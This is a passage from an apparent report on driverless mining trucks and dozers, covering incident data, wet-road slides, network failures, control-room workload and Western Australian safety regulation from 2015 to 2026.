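| Rock or earth bank that the truck detected on the road | 47 |
| Lost communications | 38 |
| Material missing from the map | 7 |
| Work area not locked properly in the software | 6 |
| Speed zone that made trucks slow down sharply | 6 |
| Dump spot that was already full | 4 |
| Map based on the wrong survey | 1 |

Only three of the 432 incidents injured anyone, so these counts are better evidence of where the system reached its limits than of how dangerous it was.

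### Wet roads

When it rained, drivers slowed down and warned one another about bad stretches without waiting for instructions. When Jimblebar took the drivers out of its trucks, it also lost the people who had been checking the roads all day. The trucks had traction control, but otherwise they depended on staff to add slower speed zones to the map. Controllers can't feel the road either, so they rely on people in the pit to tell them about its condition, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out.

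Losses of traction on wet roads made up 27% of driverless-truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine. Per hour of driving, driverless trucks had about four times as many incidents where the main hazard was a slippery road as manned trucks had where it was a bad road of any kind. Part of that gap is probably because the software reports incidents more completely. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it isn't known whether driverless trucks are more likely to slide than manned ones, but think an alert, experienced driver would probably have noticed the wet road and slowed down.

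An accident in July 2017 shows how a truck's own responses can contribute to a slide. An empty truck was going down a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h without leaving its lane. Then it crossed the edge of the lane, which triggered its hardest braking, and it slid sideways into an earth bank. The initial investigation suggested that a water cart had put too much water on the ramp. The truck's data showed that it had operated as designed.

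According to the regulator's summary, the slide lasted nine seconds, and the hardest braking began four seconds before the end. The truck therefore slowed at about 2.1 m/s² under moderate braking and 0.6 m/s² under the hardest braking. It may have reached a wetter patch. But locked wheels also grip less and can't steer, so the harder braking may have made the slide worse.

In February 2016, a driverless truck slid out of its lane on a road that a water cart had just sprayed. It returned to the lane for about 45 m, then crossed the edge again, braked heavily and slid another 20 m. Braking hard when a truck leaves its lane makes sense on a dry road, because the truck may be heading towards another vehicle, but on a wet road it can turn a small drift into a long slide.

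Mines have to keep watering their roads because dust blocks drivers' view and can confuse the trucks' sensors. But uneven watering is also dangerous. The truck that rolled onto its side in May 2018 had turned about 90 degrees as it slid, and it tipped when it moved from wet ground to dry.

Driverless trucks also wear grooves into the roads, especially at intersections, because they follow exactly the same line on each trip. A water-cart operator told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the roads had become rougher when driverless haulage arrived, and suggested shifting the trucks' paths slightly from trip to trip.

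On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain at Jimblebar, an empty driverless truck moving at about 14 km/h slid into the path of a loaded one moving at 27 km/h, and they collided. No one was hurt. Andrew Chaplyn, Western Australia's director of mine safety, said in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* that the rain had arrived so suddenly that BHP had not slowed the fleet down.

Permission lines couldn't have prevented this collision, because a sliding truck doesn't stay on the section it has clearance for. A similar collision happened in February 2020 at a Western Australian mine, when a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain.

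Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that no one was at risk in either collision, but that the result could have been much worse if an occupied light vehicle had been nearby. In March 2016, a truck had already hit a water cart with a driver in it. The truck braked for the cart, which was wetting part of the pit, but the truck's wheels locked. It is unclear from the summary whether the truck was on the wet stretch.

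Driverless trucks still slide, as do trucks with drivers. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for mid-August describes a driverless truck that was travelling at about 46 km/h when it slid 38 m and stopped in the opposite lane. The summary for the week to 4 January 2026 lists three driverless trucks and five other haul trucks that slid. The one for the week to 1 March lists five driverless trucks and two others that slid or lost control. Working out which kind slides more often would also require knowing how many of each operate in the province.

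In one of the January slides, a loaded truck travelling at only 17 km/h slid about 25 m and stopped after hitting the arches that carry power cables over the road. With good grip, it would have stopped in about 4 m once its brakes were on. The summary gives no cause, but ice or snow is likely at that time of year.

### Lost communications

A truck that has lost its radio link can't find out whether the traffic around it has changed, so it usually stops. But an abrupt stop can take the truck out of its lane, as it often did at Jimblebar, and one failed mast can cause several such stops at once, some of them on a wet ramp.

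A gentler stop would often be safer. A Hitachi truck, for example, could brake gradually over the rest of its cleared section and brake hardest only if its sensors detected something in the way. Those sensors would be its only protection until it stopped.

Restoring the network can also be dangerous. The truck that hit an excavator at Goonyella in 2023 started reversing when communications returned, Australia's Mining Monthly reported.

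An earlier collision followed the same pattern. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked one at Christmas Creek, an iron-ore mine that Fortescue runs in the Pilbara. No one was hurt. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said, "This was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system".

There are good reasons to question that statement. CIO, a technology magazine, reported that Gaines made it within days of the collision, while the company was still investigating. *Not so autonomous*, an article on a mining news site, blamed a Wi-Fi outage in its headline, and AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* also suggested the wireless network could be at fault. The trucks can't operate without the network, so it is part of an autonomous haulage system.

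The sequence of events is even harder to explain. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the reversing truck stopped when it lost the network. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it. The truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that some kind of error must have occurred.

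Someone in the control room may have told the truck to ignore the obstacle. At Jimblebar, trucks detected earth banks and stopped, then reversed over them after staff overrode the warning. If the same thing happened at Christmas Creek, Gaines could be right that no equipment failed, but the system would still have let a person send a truck into an obstacle the truck had detected. This is only a guess, because neither Fortescue nor the regulator appears to have published the investigation's findings.

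### Errors in the map and the sensors

A geofence protects people only if someone has drawn it in the right place. In May 2018, staff at a Western Australian mine changed the geofence of a driverless drill so that the drill could move to another part of its work area, but they drew the new boundary incorrectly. The drill stayed inside the boundary but drove past a line of cones into an area where people were operating another drill. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from the other drill.

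The cones marked the correct boundary, but the drill was following the map. The workers had time to call because drills move slowly. A haul truck travelling at 40 km/h would have covered the last 15 m in under 1.5 seconds.

The same kind of mismatch occurred at Jimblebar when workers closed areas but didn't lock them in the software. Manned trucks had also driven into closed areas when their drivers missed the radio call or didn't notice the light vehicle there. But a driver's missed call affected only one truck, while any truck in the fleet could enter an unlocked area.

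The ground also changes faster than staff can survey it. Every load tipped changes the dump's shape. At Jimblebar, trucks reversed into piles that weren't on the map, or tried to tip where another truck had already tipped. Their sensors sometimes detected the pile, but a technician looking at the map would see nothing there and could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

False alarms were common enough to make that mistake understandable. Trucks stopped even for tumbleweeds, and staff had to clear each truck to continue. Sudden stops pushed some trucks out of their lanes. The false alarms also got staff used to overriding warnings, which is a bad habit for the rare times when the obstacle is real.

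The sensors can also miss real obstacles. In October 2018 a driverless drill in Western Australia hit a parked light vehicle while moving to a new location. The mine stopped the rest of its driverless fleet while it tested how well the machines detected hazards.

### The 2025 accidents at Escondida

The union at BHP's Escondida mine in Chile said that a driverless truck hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and that another truck had overturned the week before. Cambero and colleagues reported that BHP disputed the timing, saying one of the accidents had happened in March. The company also said that the collision with the shovel had put no one in danger and that its internal investigation was continuing.

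The dates matter because the union presented the accidents as evidence of a "huge risk" that had appeared within a month of BHP's July announcement that its rollout at Escondida Norte was complete. If the truck overturned in March, only the collision with the shovel happened after the announcement. Neither side is a neutral source, since the union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, and BHP has an interest in defending its new fleet.

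BHP and the union also disagree about who is at risk. BHP said it had trained more than 4,800 workers and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when trucks and shovels move material in the pit. The union's president, Patricio Tapia, pointed out that workers still maintain the roads and do other jobs in the area. Most of the serious incidents in Western Australia that endangered people involved workers like these, which supports Tapia's point. BHP's statement about the shovel could still be true, but it leaves unclear whether anyone was in the cab.

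No findings from BHP's investigation appear to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether the road, the network or the map contributed to either accident.

### What mines changed

Mining companies have published little about what they changed after these incidents. Western Australia's mines department ordered adequate controls at Jimblebar after the March 2019 collision, but BHP doesn't seem to have described them publicly.

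Some improvements reduced the need for hard braking. After the 2014 collision between a truck and a water cart, mines in Western Australia got software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, so a truck can slow down well before its path crosses another vehicle's.

Speed zones also caused problems in the early days at Jimblebar. A truck that reached a 20 km/h zone would cut its speed from 60 km/h immediately, which made some trucks slide out of their lanes. A zone that staff had added to prevent slides on a wet road could therefore cause one. Slowing the trucks gradually before the zone begins would avoid this.

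Backup networks would prevent some stops, because one failure doesn't have to stop the trucks if a second transmitter covers the same stretch of road. In its report on the 2019 boarding near miss, WorkSafe WA listed limited redundancy in the communications network as a contributing factor. The report also criticised staff's ability to override functions meant as critical safety controls, a problem a better network wouldn't fix.

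Rules for rain are harder to write. Mining Technology noted that when the Jimblebar trucks collided, the state's code of practice had no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather. Such a rule depends on someone noticing the rain in time, which didn't happen at Jimblebar. One solution would be for the control system to detect when a truck's wheels slip and slow every truck heading for the same stretch of road until someone has checked it.

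The less grip the road has, the slower trucks need to go. A truck travelling at 40 km/h on a good road, with a one-second delay before it brakes at 3 m/s², needs about 32 m to stop. To stop in the same distance, it has to slow to 30 km/h if the road allows only 1.5 m/s², and to about 19 km/h at 0.5 m/s².

On a steep ramp, slowing down may not be enough. Gravity accelerates a truck down a 7-degree slope at about 1.2 m/s². If the surface is too slippery for the tyres to provide at least that much braking, the truck can't stop, however slowly it is moving, and the mine has to close the ramp until the grip improves.

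## Can a few people in a control room supervise many trucks?

A few people can keep a large driverless fleet working, and at one mine a single controller looked after about 25 trucks. But nobody can watch 25 trucks at once, so a mine can't count on its controllers to notice every collision before it happens.

### What controllers and builders do

A controller supervises a group of driverless trucks from a control room and carries out the day's mining plan. The controller assigns trucks to loaders and dumps, deals with stopped trucks, responds to alarms, and answers calls from people in the pit. A "builder" edits the roads and work areas in the software as the mine changes, and takes some of the radio calls.

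Much of this work consists of small decisions that drivers used to make. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the tasks left for people after automation. These tasks included building virtual models of the mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected, and calling trucks in to be loaded.

| Person | Can see | Can't see directly |
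| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Every truck's position, mode and destination | Wet or rough roads, and vehicles without site awareness equipment |
| Builder | The digital map | Whether the ground still matches the map |
| Worker in the pit | The road, the weather and nearby machines | Problems elsewhere in the mine, and how busy the controller is |

The builder's blind spot contributed to the 2014 water-cart collision at Jimblebar, where nobody had marked the turning loop on the ground.

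### How heavy the workload is

A controller quoted in Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, said that a manned operation had 40 drivers who could think for themselves, whereas now one controller and one builder planned all the work for about 25 trucks. The controller called the work "relentless". The 25-truck figure is one person's estimate at one mine, not an industry standard or a safe limit.

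For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin spent six years observing seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies and informally interviewing more than 100 people. She also worked as a controller for five months.

Running a fleet involved an average of 232 tasks, and controllers were responsible for carrying out 52 of them. The next busiest role had 17. Controllers who had worked with both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make their job easier, but found that it increased their workload. They also had to write shift reports by hand, although the software already recorded much of what went into them.

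Some controllers worked six hours, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, without even a toilet break. Often there was no one to replace them. Several fell asleep at their desks.

Of 50 controllers Chirgwin asked about their health, 38 reported problems such as migraines, poor sleep, weight gain and urinary tract infections. She had no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the job caused them. Controllers of manned fleets also described their workload as high, so automation can't be the only reason. The missed breaks are stronger evidence because Chirgwin saw them herself in several control rooms, though she didn't publish how often they happened.

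An experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burnout was "a big thing" among controllers. Mining companies have struggled to find and keep enough controllers as driverless fleets have grown. The shortage makes the work harder for those who remain, so more of them burn out and leave.

### Why the number of trucks is only part of the problem

A controller's workload depends on how often each truck needs help and how long each problem takes, as well as on the number of trucks. If N trucks each need help r times an hour, for an average of m minutes, the controller is busy for this share of the time:

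u = Nrm/60

Suppose the requests come at random times and vary widely in length, and the controller deals with them one at a time. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before the controller can start on a request:

W = m × u/(1 − u)

The table assumes that each truck needs two minutes of help once an hour. These are illustrative numbers rather than measurements from a mine.

| Trucks | Share of time busy | Average wait |
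| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |

Going from 20 trucks to 25 adds a quarter more work but makes the wait two and a half times as long. A control room that copes well with 20 trucks could therefore struggle with just a few more. If a builder took a quarter of the requests, the wait with 25 trucks would fall from 10 minutes to just over three.

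Most of these waits only reduce production, because a truck that needs help has usually stopped. But if someone is calling to report a slippery ramp, trucks may keep driving down it until the controller answers. Controllers can deal with urgent calls first only once they know which ones are urgent.

The workload is also less even than the formula assumes. A failed network mast can stop many trucks at once, while people in the pit call to ask what happened. Controllers in the rooms Chirgwin observed sometimes had to run manned and driverless fleets together, which added to the load. Controllers may therefore be under more pressure partway through a rollout than after it is finished.

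### Putting together what different people know

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In a driverless operation, it is distributed among people and machines, each of which has only part of the information. In *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied automated trucks, drills, loaders and coal-cutting equipment at mines in Australia and Chile, and found deficiencies in this distributed awareness.

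For example, a grader driver on a wet ramp may feel the surface getting slippery without knowing which trucks are coming, while the controller can see only the trucks. To prevent a slide, the grader driver has to report the problem, the controller has to understand which ramp it is, and someone has to use the software to slow the trucks before the next one arrives.

The call may come when the controller is busy. Controllers take radio calls, telephone calls and questions from people in the room, and people in the pit can't tell when a controller is occupied. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller receive a second radio call while still using the software to deal with the first. "Don't they listen to each other," the controller said, and then had to ask the second caller to repeat the request. Routine requests to enter the site also interrupted map editing, which needs long periods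 of concentration.

### When the control room moves to a city

Many companies have moved their controllers from the mine to a remote operations centre, which can be hundreds of kilometres away. At a conference in Brisbane, Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw people supervising bulldozers at a mine about 600 miles (970 km) away.

Screens can show the same information at any distance from the mine, and some control rooms at mines are already soundproof and closed off from the operation. But controllers who move away from the mine no longer meet the people they talk to on the radio, which is a bigger change. One underground mine moved the control room for its trains, crusher and hoist only as far as the surface. The operators came to like the convenience, but they still lost touch with the maintenance crews and with how their decisions affected maintenance. Controllers who have never worked in a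 pit may also find it harder to understand what a caller is describing.

Supervisors of underground loaders can't feel a rough road from a remote control room. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that supervisors may let the machines drive fast enough to need more unplanned repairs.

Working in a city suits people who can't fly to a remote mine for weeks at a time, and Chirgwin found that controllers at one city control centre seemed to get better breaks. But many of them had to drive for more than 30 minutes after a 12-hour shift, instead of travelling a few minutes to the mine's camp. Most of the crews still seemed to be short of staff, and moving to the city appeared to have taken away some of the controllers' authority to make decisions.

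### The collision at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a bulldozer with nobody in it reversed into a manned excavator at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. The dozers there pushed the rock and soil covering the coal along parallel strips called slots. An operator in a control station drove the first push by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it by itself. After 12 passes without intervention, the operator had to reconnect to the dozer before it could continue.

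A trainee was controlling three dozers that day under the supervision of an experienced operator. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes what happened:

1. During the morning, the excavator operator built an earth bank to separate the excavator from the dozers, but it didn't extend behind slot 16.
2. After lunch, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer. They didn't go over where each dozer was, and the excavator operator assumed that all three were at the southern end.
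3. At 1:30 pm the excavator began working south along the rock face. Piles of earth hid the dozer in slot 16 from its operator.
4. The trainee was watching one of the other two dozers when the third machine, about 50 m from slot 16, stopped pushing. The trainee switched to it and started looking for the fault.
5. At about 1:40 pm the excavator moved past the end of the bank into slot 16, and the dozer there reversed into it.
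6. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways into the base of the rock face. It hadn't reached its programmed position, so it kept driving and hit the excavator several more times.
7. The dozer's tracks began to slip. After five seconds of slipping, its software stopped it, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

The excavator operator wasn't hurt. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), an earlier notice, adds that the dozer was reversing at about 7 km/h. The excavator operator tried to radio the control station, but was on the wrong channel and other people were talking. The operator had no other way to stop the dozer from inside the cab.

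Before the collision, the trainee's screen showed video from the dozer in slot 16. Video from the dozer the trainee had selected filled the main display, and a side panel showed two small views from each of the others. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider the mistake entirely understandable, because people are very poor at watching for rare events and the trainee was busy with a fault.

Two people were also in the control station for only three working dozers, so having more people per machine wasn't enough. It isn't clear from the accounts what the trainer was looking at, but both people may have been concentrating on the same fault.

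The excavator lacked the equipment that would have made it visible to the dozers' control system. The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard in its risk assessment but decided it wasn't reasonably practicable. Wilpinjong had also expanded in stages, from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, without assessing whether the larger fleet needed more safeguards. It kept relying on controls that became weaker as it added machines.

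After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that gives a warning when a dozer comes within 25 m and stops the dozer at 20 m. At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the 5 m in between in about 2.6 seconds. A supervisor busy with another machine could easily miss a warning that short, so the automatic stop matters much more than the warning. Everyone who enters the area now also carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 m.

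A driverless haul truck's sensors might have detected the excavator, but they are less reliable in reverse.

### Which remedies have been measured?

Mines have tried several ways to make supervision easier, but there seem to be no published before-and-after figures showing that any of them reduced missed warnings or collisions.

The best-known limit on machines per person comes from the underground loader crews at Northparkes. They found that one person could control four loaders but it was too tiring, so they settled on three. The crews' judgement from doing the work is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure how many errors they made with each number of loaders.

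A person has to fill each loader's bucket by remote control on every trip, whereas a haul truck may complete many trips without help, so three loaders can't be compared directly with 25 trucks. Some Northparkes crews gave each operator three loaders, while others let any of the three operators on shift control any loader. Sharing loaders helps when one operator is overloaded, but the person who takes over a loader may not know what it has just been doing.

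Northparkes also cut the number of fault alarms. Many had helped engineers set up the system but were irrelevant to daily work, and operators had to acknowledge every one. At least once, an operator who had got used to these messages failed to react to a critical one. Removing the irrelevant alarms saves time, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick give no count of alarms or missed warnings before and after the change. Reducing false alarms from haul trucks would help in the same way. In the queueing formula, halving how often each truck needs help reduces the controller's workload as much as halving the number of trucks.

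Researchers have tested screens more formally. In trials of remote-controlled dozers, they compared different combinations of pictures, sound and motion on a standard pushing task. Picture quality affected performance most, and adding motion made no further difference. People still took longer than when driving from the cab. These trials tested how well someone could drive one machine, but didn't test whether they would notice a problem on a machine they weren't watching.

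At an automated underground coal mine, miners rotate between the control room and work underground. This shares out the tiring screen work and keeps their knowledge of the mine current, but no one appears to have measured the effect on safety. Rotating would be harder with haul trucks, because few manned trucks are left to drive. Controllers could still spend some shifts in the pit, for example checking that new roads match the map.

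A mine in Chile used simulators to teach future controllers to spot trouble early enough to stop the trucks, and set certification levels by hours of practice. Those hours don't show how well someone would handle a network failure during a busy shift. The mine also assessed candidates on their trust in autonomous systems. Trust may help people accept the new job, but a controller who trusts the trucks too much could be slower to question their actions.

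Training takes controllers away from the trucks, and Chirgwin found that companies often wouldn't release them because they didn't want to lose production.

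## How have regulators responded?

Regulators have mostly applied existing mine-safety law to driverless trucks and added guidance about the new hazards. Western Australia, where the large Pilbara fleets run, published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015. Since March 2022 it has also required mines to notify the regulator at least 45 days before introducing driverless trucks. These rules cover the equipment more thoroughly than they cover the people working around it. Few places publish enough about incidents for outsiders to tell how well the rules work.

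### The 2015 code of practice

The Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994 already required Western Australian employers to protect people at a mine from hazards as far as practicable, whether or not the trucks had drivers. Companies that designed or supplied equipment also had duties. But the employers' general duty of care didn't specify what precautions a driverless truck needs, so each mine had to work that out.

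The state's Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote the code with mine operators and equipment manufacturers. The acknowledgements list comments from industry and other Australian regulators, but none from a union or other workers' group. An advisory committee endorsed the code, and the mines minister approved it.

A code of practice is weaker than a regulation. In this one, "must" marks things the law already required and "should" marks recommendations, and most of the advice about driverless machines uses "should". A mine can choose a different method if it is at least as safe. But a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it, and inspectors can refer to it when they order a mine to make improvements or stop work.

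For example, the code lists the risk that an intersection exists in the software but not on the ground. That mismatch led to the 2014 water-cart collision at Jimblebar. A company that repeated the mistake after 2015 would find it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

The code also divides responsibility between "system builders", who design, supply or install the equipment, and the mines that use it.

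| Task | System builder | Mine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking that the site is suitable | Takes part in the risk assessment | Carries out the risk assessment |
| Wireless network and other site equipment | States what the system needs | Checks that its own equipment meets those needs |
| Risks that the design hasn't removed | Tells the mine about them | Covers them in its safety plan and procedures |
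| Keeping the system safe over its life | Supplies the safety information | Manages changes and seeks advice about them |
| Incidents | Advises the mine | Records, reports and investigates them |

This division of responsibility is useful when it is unclear who was at fault for an incident, as at Christmas Creek in 2019, where press reports blamed the Wi-Fi. Under the code, the mine would still be responsible for a weak network, because it has to check that its network is good enough for the trucks.

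The code has been less effective at getting information out of manufacturers. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that manufacturers reveal little about their software updates. The code only recommends that manufacturers supply what a mine needs to keep the system safe throughout its life, and a mine that has already bought a fleet from one supplier can't easily threaten to go elsewhere.

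### Approval and the safety test

The strongest check was the project management plan, which a company opening a new mine had to submit to the department for approval. An existing mine that introduced driverless machines was supposed to submit an addition to its plan, because the department considered the machines a substantial change.

The plan for an autonomous project had nine sections. The mine had to describe the system's limitations, the boundaries of the autonomous area, the tasks people would do inside it, and what would happen if part of the system failed. It also had to explain how it would commission the trucks, train its staff, and investigate failures. Appendices covered the detailed risk assessment, the emergency plan, and the test procedures.

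The department judged the safety of an autonomous operation against what anyone could reasonably expect from a manned one. The autonomous operation should provide "equivalent or better safety performance", even if its trucks lose communications.

That is a sensible standard, but the code doesn't include a way to measure it, and the result can depend on the measure used. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar had about 11% fewer incidents per hour than manned ones, but 97% fewer injuries. A mine could report either figure and claim to have met the standard.

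The test also compares whole operations, so a mine that prevents many injuries by taking a hundred drivers out of their cabs could pass even if its roads became more dangerous for people in graders and pickups. The general duty of care partly prevents this, because an employer owes it to each worker and can't justify a greater risk to one by making another safer.

### Which incidents mines have to report

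A driverless truck can fail in ways that a manned one can't, so the department added a table of these incidents to the code and suggested how mines should treat them under the 1994 Act.

| Incident | Example | Reportable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontrolled movement | A malfunction takes a machine out of its designated area | Yes |
| Uncommanded movement | A machine starts before the "all clear" | Yes |
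| Failure to stop | A machine keeps going after the control room or its own software commands it to stop | Yes |
| Failure to change motion | A machine doesn't change speed or direction on command | Yes |
| Collision | A machine hits a worker, a vehicle or property | Yes |
| Near miss | A machine comes close to an oncoming vehicle | Possibly |
| Other potentially serious incident | A machine switches unexpectedly between autonomous and manual modes | Possibly |
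| Failure to start | A machine stays still when the control room commands it to move | No |

The reasoning is that a machine moving when it shouldn't can kill someone, while a machine that won't move only reduces the mine's production. In 2019, two trucks drove off while operators were boarding them. This would count as uncommanded movement, even though the trucks were following their last instruction, because nobody had confirmed that the area was clear.

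But a truck that won't move can also be dangerous when someone goes out to recover it, as in 2018 and 2019. If mines reported how often trucks needed recovering, the regulator could see whether people were having to approach them more often, before one of those visits went wrong.

Slides on wet roads are hard to place in the table. A truck that slides out of its lane has moved without control, but the code's example involves a malfunction, and investigators often found that sliding trucks had worked as designed. Slides and lane departures made up 190 of the 432 driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar. A mine that read the example narrowly could leave most such incidents out of its reports unless the truck hit or nearly hit something.

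Reporting near misses also depends on judgement. A mine has to report one only if it was potentially serious, and under the code, the mine's manager makes that decision for the broad "other" category.

### From approval to notification

New work health and safety laws took effect in Western Australia on 31 March 2022. According to Mining Magazine's *New work health and safety regulations for WA mining industry*, the laws replaced the safety parts of the 1994 Act and follow a national model that every other state and territory except Victoria uses.

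Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* now sets out the general duties, and its *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* set out the detailed requirements for mines. The regulations cover driverless trucks as "externally-controlled plant", which means any machine whose operator is neither on it nor touching it. That includes remote-controlled machines, most of which the 2015 code left out.

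In Western Australia, introducing or substantially changing a driverless mobile machine or production drill is now a "high risk mining activity". The mine has to send the regulator a notice, and the state government's *Compliance forms for mining and exploration* include a form for it.

| | Project management plan | Notification since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a mine needs it | Opening a mine, or adding driverless machines to an existing one | Introducing or substantially changing driverless or remote-controlled machines |
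| Regulator's role | Approves the plan | Acknowledges the notice |
| Waiting period | None given in the 2015 code | 45 days |
| Main contents | Nine sections covering the whole project | Safety features, operating environment and limitations, risk assessment and planned operations |

The WA Government's *Notification of high risk mining activity* (2022) sets three conditions for high risk mining activities. The regulator must have acknowledged the notice, the waiting period must be over, and the mine must carry out the activity as the notice specifies.

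The mine can go ahead if the regulator only acknowledges the notice, which is a weaker check than approving a plan. The regulator can use the 45 days to ask questions, and inspectors can still prohibit unsafe work.

The third condition makes up for some of this. It requires a mine to describe its trucks' operating environment and limitations, in effect an operational design domain, and to stay within that description. If a mine gave notice that its trucks would run only in a closed pit, it would have to give a new notice before mixing them with manned trucks.

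This fits well with staged deployment, because each large expansion can bring another notice and another 45-day wait. But it is hard to decide which changes are large enough, because the schedule of high-risk activities covers any "substantial change" without explaining the phrase. Opening a second pit to the trucks would presumably count. A software update that makes trucks brake later for uncertain obstacles might matter as much for safety, but a mine operator could treat it as routine maintenance.

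Waiting periods in the schedule range from 15 to 45 days. Driverless trucks have the 45-day wait, as do sinking a shaft and building a dam for mine waste. A mine that wants to use a dredge must also submit a review by an independent naval architect. But no independent engineer has to review a driverless haulage system, although its software is probably harder for a mines inspector to assess than the stability of a dredge.

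Mines also have continuing duties after the trucks start. The regulations treat roads and vehicle areas as a principal mining hazard, meaning one that could kill several people. Every mine must have a plan for managing this hazard that covers how driverless machines interact with other vehicles and with people on foot.

Employers must also retrain and reassess workers whenever equipment or systems of work change, and a company that doesn't can be fined up to A$21,000. The fine is small compared with the cost of running a haul truck, but the duty is binding and would apply if a supplier redesigned the screen that shows drivers the permission lines.

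### The 2026 road and traffic code

Western Australia has updated its laws faster than its advice on driverless machines. The regulator's web page for the Department of Mines and Petroleum code, last updated in February 2025, still explains the code in terms of the 1994 Act and the project management plan. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in a government directory for businesses, lists the same code under the 2020 Act. So a mine has to follow one approval process while applying advice written for another.

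The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's newer code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), covers mine traffic in general. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee endorsed it on 17 June 2026, according to the committee's *Communique* (2026), and the state then published it.

Only a little over one of the document's 109 pages is about autonomous machines. Much of that text comes from the 2015 code, but a notification replaces the project management plan. The section ends by referring readers to the 2015 code for details. The list of machines now also includes driverless water carts, road trains and vehicles that load explosives into drill holes.

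The new material reflects what went wrong at mines. The department tells companies to assess the risk that overwatered roads will cause loss of traction, emergency braking and loss of control, which closely matches the July 2017 slide. It also lists recovering stopped trucks, separating light vehicles and managing human factors. It also says companies should consult the system's future users throughout its design and decide in advance what would count as a successful introduction.

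Some of the most useful advice for driverless trucks is in the general sections. The department advises water-cart operators to spray roads in patches and avoid soaking ramps, junctions and braking areas. It says mines should have procedures for heavy rain, which may include slowing or stopping traffic, and for inspecting roads before reopening them. It also tells mines to consider collision-avoidance equipment or explain why they didn't. Wilpinjong, a mine in New South Wales, had rejected such equipment before its 2019 collision.

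The code contains a formula for the distance a vehicle needs to stop:

d = (R + B)V/3.6 + V²/(254(f + 0.01g))

Here d is the distance in metres and V is the speed in km/h. R is the operator's reaction time and B is the time the brakes take to engage, both in seconds. The friction factor f depends on the road surface, and g is the slope in percent, which is negative going downhill. The department suggests 0.47 for f on a good, dry road if a mine has no measurements of its own.

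The department tells mines to keep vehicles far enough apart for the worst case, which means a fully loaded truck with worn tyres going downhill on a wet road.

Because a driverless truck has no operator, the mine has to replace the operator's reaction time, R, with the delay in the truck's sensors, software and, for some commands, its radio link. The code gives no figures for these delays, so the mine needs them from the manufacturer.

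Other parts of the code don't fit driverless trucks. For example, it recommends devices that stop a vehicle from moving when the driver's seat is empty, and a competent operator in control whenever the engine is running. Taken literally, this would rule out driverless haulage, which the department obviously doesn't intend, so mines have to decide which of the general rules apply to a truck with an empty cab. Two mines could reasonably decide differently.

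### Gaps in the guidance

The 2015 code considers human factors. Its list of risks includes people overriding alarms, checking on failed machines, switching modes by accident, and restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it. Several of these mistakes later contributed to incidents, so the working group had identified many of the right problems.

The code tells mines to test the trucks' safety systems and record the results with the software version, but it has no similar test of whether a tired driver can find a permission line on a screen at night, or whether people approaching a stopped truck look at its mode lights. A mine could run both tests cheaply before letting the trucks into a busy area.

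The regulator paid very little attention to rain in 2015. The 2026 code covers it better, but sets no rainfall threshold at which driverless trucks must slow down or stop. A single statewide threshold would be hard to justify, because the same rainfall can make one ramp dangerous and leave another usable. The regulator could instead require each mine to set its own limits, based on braking tests, and include them in its notice.

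The 2015 code also doesn't apply to remote operations centres. This omission is strange, since controllers hundreds of kilometres away can tell a truck to ignore an obstacle. Their employers still have a general duty to protect them, and a mine's project management plan had to describe its central control room. But neither code limits the number of trucks per controller or requires someone to cover breaks. Chirgwin saw controllers work whole shifts without leaving their desks, so general duties alone had not been enough at the sites she visited.

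A more basic criticism is that the guidance relies heavily on functional safety. The 2015 code recommends that a system shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. That would have done little to prevent the 2019 boarding near miss, because the trucks had already stopped.

The code calls for mines to assess how people interact with the system, not just whether the equipment is reliable. Functional safety is still necessary, because a truck with unreliable brakes is dangerous however well people understand it. The problem is the code's emphasis. It lists several technical standards for reliable control systems but gives much less guidance on how people interact with the system.

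### International standards and industry guidelines

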